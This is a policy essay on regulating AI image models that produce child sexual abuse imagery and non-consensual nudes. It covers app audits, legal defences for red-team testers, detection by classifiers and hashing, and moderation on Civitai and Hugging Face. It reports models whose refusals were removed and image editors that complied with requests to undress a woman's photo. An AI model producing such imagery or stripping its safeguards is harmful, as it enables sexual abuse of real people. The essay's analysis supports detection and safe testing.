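If purpose were the test, probably none of these apps would count as made for abuse. A reasonable person might suspect a few, such as one whose tutorial invited users to put a face wherever their imagination dared and promised not to judge them. A capability test would cover the 125 apps that completed at least one nude swap. The safeguards definition would cover the 109 that completed all four swaps, and probably some of the 16 that were inconsistent. Daffalla and colleagues expected the EU's rule on missing safeguards, then still a draft,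 to cover such apps.

The audit probably missed many unsafe apps because it used one search term and excluded apps that only swap faces in video. Four tests are also too few to prove that an app is safe. An app that blocks 80% of nude pictures would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing all four, if each result is independent. The choice of pictures matters too, since half of the partially safe apps failed only on one of the pairs showing a person with dark skin. Some filters may also treat AI-generated pictures differently from real photographs.

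These results support requiring companies to install and test nudity filters, not criminalising possession of a face-swap app. Millions of people have these apps for harmless reasons and have no practical way to know which ones would accept a nude picture. Most of the apps appear to process pictures on the company's servers, so the company can add a filter without changing anything on users' phones. The study recommends that app stores require such safeguards and check them by hand.

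### Measuring how specialised a model is

A face-swap app does much the same thing to a nude picture as to a film still, so it is capable of abuse without being specialised for it. A similar distinction would be useful for weights. One way to make it is to compare an adapted model with its base model:

specialisation = r₁ − r₀

Here r₀ is the share of the base model's outputs that are abusive in a fixed test, and r₁ is the adapted model's share in the same test. None of the British, EU or American laws uses this measure, but it builds on the method of Creţu and colleagues. They estimated the chance, r, that one try would produce the unwanted picture. They then calculated how many tries would give a 95% chance of at least one success, which is the smallest n for which

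1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The figures in the next table are invented. They assume that authorised testers give every model the same 1,000 prompts.

| Invented model | Abusive outputs from the base model | Abusive outputs from the adapted model | Specialisation | Tries needed before and after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse adapter on a cautious base model | 2 | 640 | 63.8 points | 1,497 and 3 |
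| Adult-content adapter on the same base model | 2 | 30 | 2.8 points | 1,497 and 99 |
| Landscape adapter on a permissive base model | 400 | 405 | 0.5 points | 6 and 6 |
| Abuse adapter on the permissive base model | 400 | 640 | 24 points | 6 and 3 |

Under a capability test, the landscape adapter would count as a serious problem, because the combined model produces abuse imagery in about 40% of tries. The comparison shows that the adapter contributed almost nothing to that rate. The comparison also distinguishes the abuse adapter from the adult-content adapter, although both increase the rate on the cautious base model.

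The difference from the base model is a better measure than the ratio, which can mislead. The adult-content adapter makes abusive output 15 times as common, which sounds alarming even though 97% of its output is not abusive. The ratio is also unstable when the base rate is very low. Two abusive pictures in 1,000 from the base model are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000, so the abuse adapter's ratio could be below 100 or above 2,000. Its difference from the base model would still be close to 64 percentage points.

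The measure has serious weaknesses. The same abuse adapter scores 63.8 points on one base model and 24 on the other, so the result depends partly on a file that someone else made. The measure also needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, but a base model has none and a merge may have several. The result also depends on the prompts. If testers ask directly for abuse imagery, a permissive base model may produce it so often that an adapter can hardly raise the rate. If they use only neutral prompts, they may miss an adapter that responds to one unusual word.

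Testers also have to decide which pictures count as abusive, and people disagree about the apparent age of an invented person. Testing with a harmless substitute avoids producing illegal pictures, but a model may behave differently when generating abuse imagery. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own test, which could not cover sexual poses or pictures without faces.

Testing adapters separately can also miss abuse imagery that they produce together. Tested alone on a cautious base model, the teenager's adapter might produce 1,000 clothed portraits and score zero. The explicit adapter might also score zero because it depicts only adults. Together, the two could produce abuse imagery in most tries. Testers cannot try every combination of millions of files, so they should start with those the defendant saved or used.

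A high score is therefore better used as evidence of purpose than as the definition of the crime. It makes an innocent explanation less likely, although a careless maker could have trained an adapter on a large collection without looking through it. A low score should not lead to an acquittal if the maker's messages plainly describe an abusive purpose.

### Artists, makers of adult content and researchers

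Many people have lawful reasons to want models that produce sexual content. Mink and colleagues interviewed 28 people in 2025, including artists, writers, software developers and sex workers. Sixteen of them made images by combining open models, adapters and other tools themselves. One disabled artist who had depended on volunteers to carry out ideas could now make the work alone. Others used AI to explore their gender or sexuality, and one said privacy was the main concern for many friends, who could run a model on their own hardware.

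Artists also object to general models leaving out sex. *World Simulator* (2026), an art project about queer erotica, points out the irony of calling a video model a simulator of the world when its makers have removed sexual content. It takes no position on whether developers should restore that content. But if every model without filters were illegal, artists could explore this subject only through companies that chose to allow it.

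These creators could instead use commercial services that check users' ages, and some large AI companies have begun to allow adult content on this basis. But a company can change its policy at any time, and customers have to trust it with records of their sexual interests. Running a model on a home computer avoids both problems.

A stronger reply is that lawful and abusive creators often share the same communities and tools. Mink and colleagues recruited mostly from groups that prohibited NCII, yet three of the 28 interviewees disclosed that they had made it, which none had mentioned in the screening survey. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common such abuse is, and others may have kept quiet, but it does show that a community's rules are weak evidence of what its members do. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) similarly argues that adapters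 offer unprecedented creative opportunities but also make deepfakes and misogynistic imagery easier to produce.

The overlap justifies investigating people who target real victims, but not treating every explicit model as abusive. An artist can make erotic images of invented adults without using a stranger's face, and no adult art depends on a model made to depict child abuse. A definition based on purpose would exclude most of this work, as long as courts do not treat sexual content alone as proof of an abusive purpose.

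Some research questions can be answered only by studying altered models. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), for example, compared ordinary language models with versions whose refusals had been removed, and found that the altered versions were also more optimistic in their decisions. This matters to anyone who uses such a model and assumes that only its refusals have changed.

If Parliament extended the British offences to uncensored models, many of these researchers might be unable to rely on the crime-prevention defence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Requiring authorisation is reasonable for the few researchers who need to handle a model made for child abuse, but it would be excessive for everyone who studies how an ordinary language model behaves without refusals.

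### Whether "uncensored" can be a legal category

People use the word "uncensored" for several changes. With image models, it may mean that someone has switched off a filter or added sexual content. With language models, it usually means that someone has altered the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) uses the second meaning and counts 3,471 original models of this kind that at least 1,055 makers published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026.

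The report also examined 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored language models. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and hacking, and the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%.

These figures are a poor argument for a ban aimed at sexual abuse imagery. Most of the malicious uses that 10a Labs lists have nothing to do with sexual images, and a text-only language model cannot produce such images. Some of the applications classed as "ambiguous" may also be abusive, so the true share could be well above 25%. But if possessing the underlying model were a crime, people who use it to run an ordinary chatbot or sort documents would be guilty along with the fraudsters.

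Whether a model counts as "uncensored" also depends on what its original developer chose to block. If one company trains its model to refuse violent fiction and another does not, removing the first model's refusals makes it "uncensored", while the second is considered ordinary even if it writes the same stories. A model that never learned to refuse anything would not count as altered. Some refusals can also remain after removal. 10a Labs mentions a commercially commissioned model that reportedly still refused 2.2% of requests, and no obvious percentage separates a censored model from an uncensored one.

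A narrower offence could cover only people who remove a safeguard against child sexual abuse material. But the usual methods weaken many refusals together, so a security researcher who wants a model to explain malicious code may also remove its refusals about child abuse without wanting to. The law could exclude the researcher by requiring proof that the person altered the model in order to make abuse imagery. For image models, section 46A already covers that conduct as adapting a thing for creating such images, so the word "uncensored" would add nothing to the offence.

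The label "uncensored" is too vague and covers too many lawful users to define a possession offence, but it can help show what a model is for. Advertising an uncensored image model on a child abuse forum is considerable evidence of its purpose, whereas a novelist's download of an uncensored language model is not. Regulators could also ask a company that sells an uncensored image service what it has done to prevent CSAM and NCII.

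## Testing a model without breaking the law

The most direct way to find out whether a model produces child sexual abuse material is to prompt it to do so. In Britain, anyone who succeeds has made an indecent pseudo-photograph, which is an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978 even if they only wanted to check a filter.

A company would probably still be making the images in law if it used a program to generate them, score them automatically and delete them before anyone looked. This is because the 1978 Act treats data that can be converted into a pseudo-photograph as if it were one.

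The police are in a better position to test a model because section 1B of the 1978 Act gives a defence to a person who proves that making an image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. Section 46B of the Sexual Offences Act has a similar defence for possessing the model. A defence expert can rely on both, because checking the prosecution's claims is part of the proceedings. An examiner can therefore run a seized model, but because making the images must be necessary, there is good reason to look first for evidence that doesn't require making illegal images, and to generate as few as possible.

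A developer testing a new product is in a much weaker legal position. It could argue that its tests prevent crime, but its staff would have to prove in court that each image was necessary. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) accepts that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for such material. Releasing a model untested is also risky. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that simply providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk.

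### The British defence for authorised testers

The Crime and Policing Bill originally let ministers authorise tests only to investigate CSA image-generators, the models covered by section 46A. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a broader power. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that it would also cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and text such as advice on grooming.

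The final version is in section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating a defence for people he or she has authorised to test technology. The section protects no one until those regulations are made. Authorised testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a model to create prohibited material, or test whether a model can be used to create it. The first purpose suits a suspicious adapter from a forum, and the second suits a general image model before its release.

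The Act sets no qualifications for testers. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) says they will come from the technology industry and child protection charities, and MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation as a possible tester. The memorandum says ministers could also authorise their own officials. An academic could presumably apply, but has no right to be approved.

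In the Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, the government promised "rigorous conditions", but the Act leaves the details to ministers. They can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not the choice of each tester. The government argues that this lets ministers update technical requirements and approve new testers quickly. But Parliament passed the defence without knowing how testers would have to store the images, who would see them or when they would have to delete them.

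Ministers have been able to make the regulations since 29 June 2026, but do not appear to have published any. Until they do, nobody can rely on the new defence, and a company that generates abuse images in a test is in the same legal position as before the Act.

The defence can cover making and possessing abuse images, possessing a CSA image-generator and creating a fake intimate image of an adult. The list of offences leaves out section 66I, which bans making or supplying undressing tools. A tester can legally possess such a tool and use it on photographs of consenting adults, but a laboratory that builds an undressing model to test a filter, or sends a seized one to another laboratory, might need a defence. Ministers can add section 66I to the list by regulations, and it would be sensible to do so.

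Section 111 permits testing but does not require it, although MLex's summary says that developers will face "new obligations". A company that never applies for authorisation does not breach the section. The system will probably work best for large companies and for a few specialist laboratories that test other people's models. A small developer is unlikely to pay for secure facilities of its own, but it could send a general model to an authorised laboratory before release.

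### Testing in the European Union

The EU's AI Act creates a similar difficulty. A provider of a general image system may have to show that its safeguards against abuse imagery are adequate, which is hard to do without red-teaming, where testers act as hostile users and try to defeat the safeguards.

According to Recital 13 of the European Union regulation that added the ban on CSAM systems, the ban should not prevent red-teaming to assess a system's compliance where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which does not require countries to punish conduct unless it is "without right", so they can exempt legitimate work by police and others.

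The recital therefore removes an obstacle in the AI Act but not in national criminal law. A company could legally run a test in a country that exempts authorised testers, then commit a crime by running the same test in a country that does not. Doing all such testing in a country with a clear exemption would be safest, though moving the images between countries could raise further problems.

The recital does not mention the separate ban on systems that make intimate images of adults. A company can test for such images more easily, because the ban does not apply if the person depicted has explicitly consented.

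### No safe harbour in the United States

American testers have no general protection under federal law, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing abuse material, but a state exemption does not prevent a federal prosecution. The Anderegg ruling would not help much, because it protects a person who keeps obscene images at home, not a company that makes them in its office.

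This uncertainty affects even child-protection organisations. Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, relies on partners who are legally allowed to store and review abuse material. If one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for those partners to tell them why. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

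Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would protect testers from prosecution if they met set conditions. The main worry is that offenders would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors, which would make impostors easier to exclude but leave out independent researchers.

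The Justice Department could act sooner by stating in a public letter that it will not prosecute genuine testers. It adopted a comparable policy in 2022 for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw the letter, and a company might hesitate to keep records of tests that could become evidence against it. Private agreements with the department would reduce this uncertainty for the companies that obtained them, but Pfefferkorn doubts that the department could negotiate one with every developer.

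In a New York Times article listed on her Stanford HAI page, Riana Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings after the Grok scandal. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes an argument that current law does not correctly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users.

No bill before Congress appears to contain the safe harbour she wants. The nearest is the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators Cornyn and Kim introduced in July 2025. It concerns screening training data for abuse images, not testing what a finished model can generate. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reports that the bill would protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith. Legilist lists the bill's last action as referral to a Senate committee that month.

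Congress has been more willing to consider protection for companies that help the police. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes a bill to protect approved cloud companies that store abuse material for law enforcement under contract and meet security requirements. The bill had passed one chamber by May 2026. A safe harbour for testers could likewise cover only approved organisations that follow security rules, though storing existing evidence is easier to defend politically than generating new images.

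### Names, captions and messages

Investigators can often learn what a model is for without running it. They can start with its file name and description, but these are weak evidence alone. Some makers put harmless labels on abusive models, and someone can give a harmless file a shocking name as a joke or to get another person into trouble.

The training material is better evidence because it shows what the maker wanted the model to learn. People usually train an adapter on pictures paired with captions. Some training programs also write details into the finished file, such as the name of the base model, the number of pictures and how often each caption word appeared. If the captions describe child abuse, the maker will struggle to claim that the adapter had an innocent purpose. But other programs don't record these details, and anyone can edit them, so their absence doesn't show what the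 adapter was trained on.

Many makers also put an unusual word, called a trigger word, in every caption so that users can call up the subject by typing it. A trigger word may be meaningless to an outsider but match a victim's name or a term in the maker's messages. It can also link several files to the same maker.

Chat logs, searches and saved prompts are evidence of what the people involved knew and intended. A buyer's request for a model of a particular child is clearer evidence of the file's purpose than any test could provide. Messages can also help an innocent person, for example by showing that they asked for a portrait model and complained about what they received.

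None of this evidence requires generating a new abuse image. A suspicious file name is much stronger evidence when it matches the captions, the seller's advertisement and the buyer's request. Cases are more difficult when the file is unlabelled and there are no messages or training pictures, and investigators then have to examine the model itself.

### Tests on lawful substitutes

Testers can ask a model for something legal that resembles the prohibited material in a relevant way, as Creţu and colleagues did with a child wearing glasses. According to Mithani, Thorn suggests a simpler test, in which testers should assume that a model able to draw both a child and a nude adult can combine them. Both pictures are generally lawful, so a company can run this test without special permission. A positive result is a reasonable warning for a developer deciding which safeguards to add, but it is poor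 evidence for a prosecutor because many general models can draw both.

Testing a model on a lawful substitute for abuse imagery, such as a picture of a child in glasses, can give misleading results. The test would overstate the danger of a model that draws the child in glasses but refuses every request for abuse imagery, and understate the danger of an adapter that was trained on abuse images but doesn't improve the model's ability to draw glasses.

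*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the industry group Tech Coalition, acknowledges that using lawful substitutes limits what testing can reveal. It also warns that a count of failures means little without the number of attempts. Five hundred harmful outputs would be a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million.

A test with no failures needs similar care. If n independent attempts produce nothing harmful, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

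3 ÷ n

at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand clean attempts therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.3%. At that rate, a user who generated 10,000 pictures would still get about 30 harmful ones, and a user who deliberately looked for weaknesses might get many more.

Lawful tests sometimes produce illegal pictures by accident. The Tech Coalition advises companies to decide in advance how they will handle and report these pictures. It has created a standard form for reporting them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for abuse reports. The form includes a statement that the picture came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which should save the police from looking for one.

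### Classifiers that read the weights

Another method is to examine the numbers in the file, as Africa and colleagues do in their work on detecting abusive adapters. They use a classifier, a program that learns to sort adapters from examples labelled as abusive or not. It learns patterns in how the adapters change the base model, and can then score a new adapter without generating a picture.

An adapter changes a layer by adding BA, the product of its two thin matrices. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the file but leaves BA, and therefore the pictures, the same. A classifier given B and A separately could treat the two versions as different adapters, so it is safer to give it the product.

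Such a classifier is quick and avoids generating illegal output, but its developers need abusive adapters to train it on. Once section 46A is in force, possessing those examples in Britain will be an offence unless a defence applies. This legal risk is one of the best arguments for authorising testers soon. Adapters for different base models also differ in size and structure, so a classifier trained on one family of models may fail on another and will need new examples as base models change.

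A classifier's high accuracy is convincing only if the test was difficult. Abuse adapters are easy to distinguish from adapters for cars and landscapes, but hard to distinguish from adapters for explicit images of adults, which change many of the same features of the base model. A classifier that did well on a mixed collection could therefore still wrongly flag many adult-content adapters. It also could not determine why someone had trained a likeness adapter on ordinary photographs, because the weights do not record the reason.

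### Matching known files

Once investigators have established that a file is abusive, they can recognise exact copies by hashing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and two different files are so unlikely to share one that investigators can ignore the possibility. An organisation can therefore check a file against a list of codes without opening the model or needing its own copy of anything illegal.

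The weakness of hash matching is that changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Someone can do this by editing the description stored in the file or by saving the weights at lower precision, which people do simply to make the file smaller. For example, a computer stores 0.1 as about 0.1000000015 in four bytes and about 0.0999756 in two. The difference rarely has much effect on the pictures, but it changes the hash. Merging models also changes the hash, because it alters most of the numbers in the file.

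Perceptual hashing is a partial solution for services that look for abuse images. It gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so it can recognise a photograph after someone has resized it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that Ofcom is extending hash matching to more sites, including pornography services. But perceptual hashing works by comparing images with known ones, and a weights file has no appearance to compare.

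Border scans also detect only material already in the Child Abuse Image Database, according to the government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, so they would miss a traveller's new abuse images. They would also miss an adapter unless the police had added that exact file to the database.

A closer equivalent for models would compare the changes that two adapters make. If U and V are lists of all the numbers in their respective changes to the base model, a standard measure of similarity is

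similarity = (U · V) ÷ (|U| × |V|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the size of each list. Identical changes score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A copy saved at lower precision should score very close to 1. An equal merge of two unrelated adapters of the same size would score about 0.71 against each of them, and an equal merge of ten about 0.32. These scores could reveal a known adapter inside a merge, which exact hashing would miss.

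Two people who independently train adapters on similar pictures may change the base model in similar ways, so a middling similarity score could mean that two adapters have a common origin or only that they were trained on the same subject. An exact hash match can prove which file a person has, but a similarity score is better used to decide which files an expert should examine.

### What a flag means

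Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of what it flags when it searches for something rare. As an invented example, suppose people upload 1,000,000 models to a site and 0.5% of them are abusive. A detector catches 95% of the abusive models and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Not abusive | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
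| Total | 24,650 | 975,350 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,750 of the 24,650 flagged models, or 19%, are abusive. The detector wrongly flags a small share of harmless models, but there are 199 harmless models for every abusive one. If abusive models were ten times rarer, about 2% of the flags would be correct.

A site that automatically deleted every flagged model would remove 19,900 lawful ones, many of them probably by artists who make adult content. It could instead hide flagged models until a person had reviewed them. At ten minutes per model, the review would take about 4,100 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Without authorisation, reviewers could not test the models by running them, because if a flag were correct they would generate abuse imagery. They would have to rely on the lawful evidence.

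Automatic deletion is easier to justify with fewer false alarms. For 95% of flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless model in 4,000, instead of one in 50. A second detector with the same error rates would also help. If the two detectors' mistakes were independent, about 92% of the models flagged by both would be abusive. But an adult-content adapter that confuses one detector may well confuse the other, which would make the improvement smaller.

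If other evidence already gives a file on a suspect's laptop a 50% chance of being abusive, a flag from the same detector raises that to about 98%. Prosecutors would have to avoid telling a jury that a 2% false alarm rate always leaves a 2% chance that a flagged file is innocent, because in the search of a million uploads that chance was 81%.

Even 98% is a poor basis for convicting someone when the detector's score comes without an explanation, particularly if the prosecution already used the same file name or message to reach the original 50%. A criminal court should expect an expert to examine the file and explain how it differs from a lawful one. Exact hash matches are much safer, provided someone has properly established what the original file was.

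Correctly identifying a model proves only what the file is. Download records and messages are better evidence of whether the defendant knew this, or had cause to suspect it, than any test of the model.

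## How model hubs remove abusive models

A model hub has to assess every file its users upload, whereas police usually examine one suspect's files at a time. The hub often has only a name and a short description to go on, and other people can download the file while it decides.

Hawkins and colleagues tried to count how many of these files copy real people. They collected the details of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", after checking that the tag almost always meant a realistic model of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

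The researchers also labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. About 2,080 reproduced a real person's likeness, nearly always a woman's. Civitai hosted nearly 1,900 of these and Hugging Face 197. They judged each model by its name and description, so they would have missed any with a vague name and description.

The Oxford researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their study cannot show how many downloads led to fake nudes. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models also carried the tag "sexy", though only 0.2% carried "nude". Wagner and Cetinić, who also studied Civitai, estimate that about 15% of its 221,304 adapters, or roughly 33,000, reproduced the likenesses of particular people, which is close to the Oxford count.

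These 34,439 model files came from 2,804 accounts. About half of the accounts uploaded only one file each, and the other half uploaded 96% of the total, including one account that uploaded 975. Banning repeat uploaders could therefore achieve much more than deleting files one at a time, at least until they opened new accounts.

### From a report to a deletion

If a woman finds a model adapter trained to reproduce her face on Hugging Face, she can use the report button on the file's page, choose a reason and describe the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, the report opens a public discussion.

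Public discussions are better suited to reporting broken files than abusive models. A woman who uses one to report a model for making fake nudes of her publicly links her name to it and warns the uploader that she has found it. She can email Hugging Face's safety team instead. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent but also favours "collaborative resolutions" to conflicts between users, which seem unlikely to help in a case like hers.

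A moderator then has to decide whether the file breaks the rules. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people in it, and any sexual content involving minors. Hawkins and colleagues also found a rule against publishing content without the consent of the people represented, and thought every likeness model they had found on the site probably broke it. But the news site 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, published in July 2025, that nothing in the policy explicitly forbade models of real people.

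An adapter contains no visible sexual content until someone uses it to generate images. If the uploader leaves out sample pictures and any mention of sex, a moderator who applies only the rule on sexual content may find no breach. Running the model could settle the question, but it could also produce an illegal image if the person depicted is under eighteen.

Moderators have applied the rules unevenly in other areas too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed models that imitated the Chinese president but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company took down a model advertised for cyberattacks but left similar ones up without explaining why.

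If the moderator agrees with the woman, Hugging Face deletes the file, but everyone who has already downloaded it still has a copy. The uploader can also post it again under another name unless the company closes the account or blocks the file's hash. If the file is reposted, she has to find the new copy and start again.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Until May 2025, Civitai's ban on showing real people in a sexual or suggestive way had a loophole. Hawkins and colleagues found that the ban covered only pictures on the site, such as the samples on a model's page. An uploader could post an adapter of an actress with samples that showed her clothed, even if its description hinted at other uses.

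Civitai had also encouraged people to make likeness models. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a feature that let users offer virtual currency for the best model of a subject they chose. Most of the targets were celebrities and influencers, but at least one was a private person with no significant public presence online. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that Civitai later, after criticism from the news site, stopped its own image generator from accepting prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms.

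Civitai was stricter about models depicting children. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed to produce realistic pictures of minors, and they cite Civitai's report that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. The company was also removing about five to ten such models a month. Nobody outside Civitai can tell how many it missed, but the blocked uploads show that a hub can stop some abusive files before publication.

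404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned several kinds of fetish content in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The site also stopped users from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

On 22 May 2025 Civitai went further and banned all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) gives the example of fan art of Indiana Jones, which the ban covers because Harrison Ford played him. Civitai said it had to make the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. It also mentioned the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's AI Act, although neither law then prohibited likeness models.

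In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) welcomed the ban and expected it to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in their study. Civitai eventually deleted at least 50,000 models, according to figures Wagner and Cetinić gave 404 Media. Its records already included a flag for models of real people, which probably made the removal much easier.

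Payment companies therefore achieved within weeks what complaints from the people depicted had not. But they can pressure only sites that need them, and Hugging Face depends much less on paying fans of adult content. Payment companies also have no duty to hear from the people affected. The ban removed abusive models, but also lawful satire and models people had made of themselves.

### How the deleted models returned

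Civitai let uploaders keep access to their models for a short time before it deleted the files. Other users had already started to organise an archive, and hundreds joined a chat channel to collect the models and upload them to Hugging Face. In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them there. Many had meaningless names, so neither a moderator nor the person depicted could recognise the models from their pages. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions.

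Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that the banned models "simply migrated" to Hugging Face, citing this as an example of enforcement that comes late and leaves victims to discover the abuse. Their point about victims is fair, but the 5,000 models were only about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted. Others may have gone elsewhere or escaped notice. Even so, the ban would have made it much harder for someone browsing casually to find a model of a particular woman.

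The two hubs could have prevented many of the re-uploads by sharing file hashes. Civitai identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash. If it had given Hugging Face the hashes of the models it was deleting, Hugging Face could have recognised unchanged copies even if they had been renamed. Uploaders could have evaded the check by altering the files slightly, but that would have added a step for people who were copying thousands of them.

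If hubs shared a list, a match should normally lead to a review, because a file that breaks Civitai's ban on models depicting any real person does not necessarily break Hugging Face's rules. Automatic blocking would be reasonable for files that a specialist organisation had already confirmed were made to generate CSAM.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, from later in July 2025, describes more serious cases. Journalists found a model explicitly intended for sexual content that depicted an actress as a teenager. Its sample pictures looked real, and a reverse image search returned photographs of her as a child. The model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. A second model, for video, referred to her appearance in a film released when she was fifteen, and its uploader kept it among models meant for pornography.

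Dozens of other models had file names that openly described pornographic uses of named women. A keyword search could have found these models, so the difficulty of inspecting weights does not explain why they were still there. A spokesperson told Transformer that the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found.

The journalists sent Hugging Face links to everything they had reviewed. The company removed some of the models but left others up, including the video model of the actress, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that the company had since removed the model with the teenage likeness and some or all of the uploaders' other content, but that most of their accounts still existed. Another user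 was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of women in or around politics.

### The AI Forensics audit

Hugging Face also lets users publish small apps, called Spaces, that run in a web browser. Visitors to an image-editing Space can upload a photograph, type a request and get an edited image without installing a model. The research group AI Forensics audited these apps in the summer of 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) report three tests in *Unmoderated by Design*.

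The first study looked for safeguards. The researchers collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces in each of 14 categories and used a language model to read the source code of those that produced images or video. About 3% checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's prompt or picture.

The second test used the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. Each model was given a picture of a woman and a six-word request to undress her, with no attempt to trick the model. The woman was AI-generated, so the test harmed nobody. Seven of the nine models complied.

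The third test measured what visitors asked for. The researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual. These Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, which another AI model sorted. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

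| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of those | 622 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Depicting a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

These results are strong evidence that people use general image editors on Hugging Face to try to undress women, most of whom are not famous. They are weaker evidence of how common this is, because the decoys' visitors chose to come. People who want ordinary edits can use ChatGPT or Gemini, which block requests to undress people. Users whose requests were blocked there have more reason to try an unknown app. Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because the decoys had no sexual branding, but the share on ordinary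 Spaces could be higher or lower.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or IP addresses, so they cannot tell how many people sent the 1,081 requests. Someone who got an error message may have reworded the request several times. The researchers also do not know how many of the people in the pictures were real. They checked some of the AI model's classifications by hand but did not publish an error rate. This omission matters most for the small group of requests about minors.

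The 3% figure is the share of popular apps whose own developers had added an output filter that the code review could detect. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* wrongly describes it as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforces its policy. The review could have missed safeguards trained into a model, although the second test suggests that few of the leading editors had effective ones.

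The audit covered hosted apps and does not show how many files on the hub were made for abuse. WIRED reports that the tested models were mostly presented as general image editors. Most of them would not meet the British definition of a CSA image-generator, but some could fall under the AI Act's rule on missing safeguards.

### The replies from Hugging Face and Brussels

On 30 July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites the company's reported response to the audit. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether the company had tried to do so, how it reviewed apps before publication,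 and how many apps it had removed.

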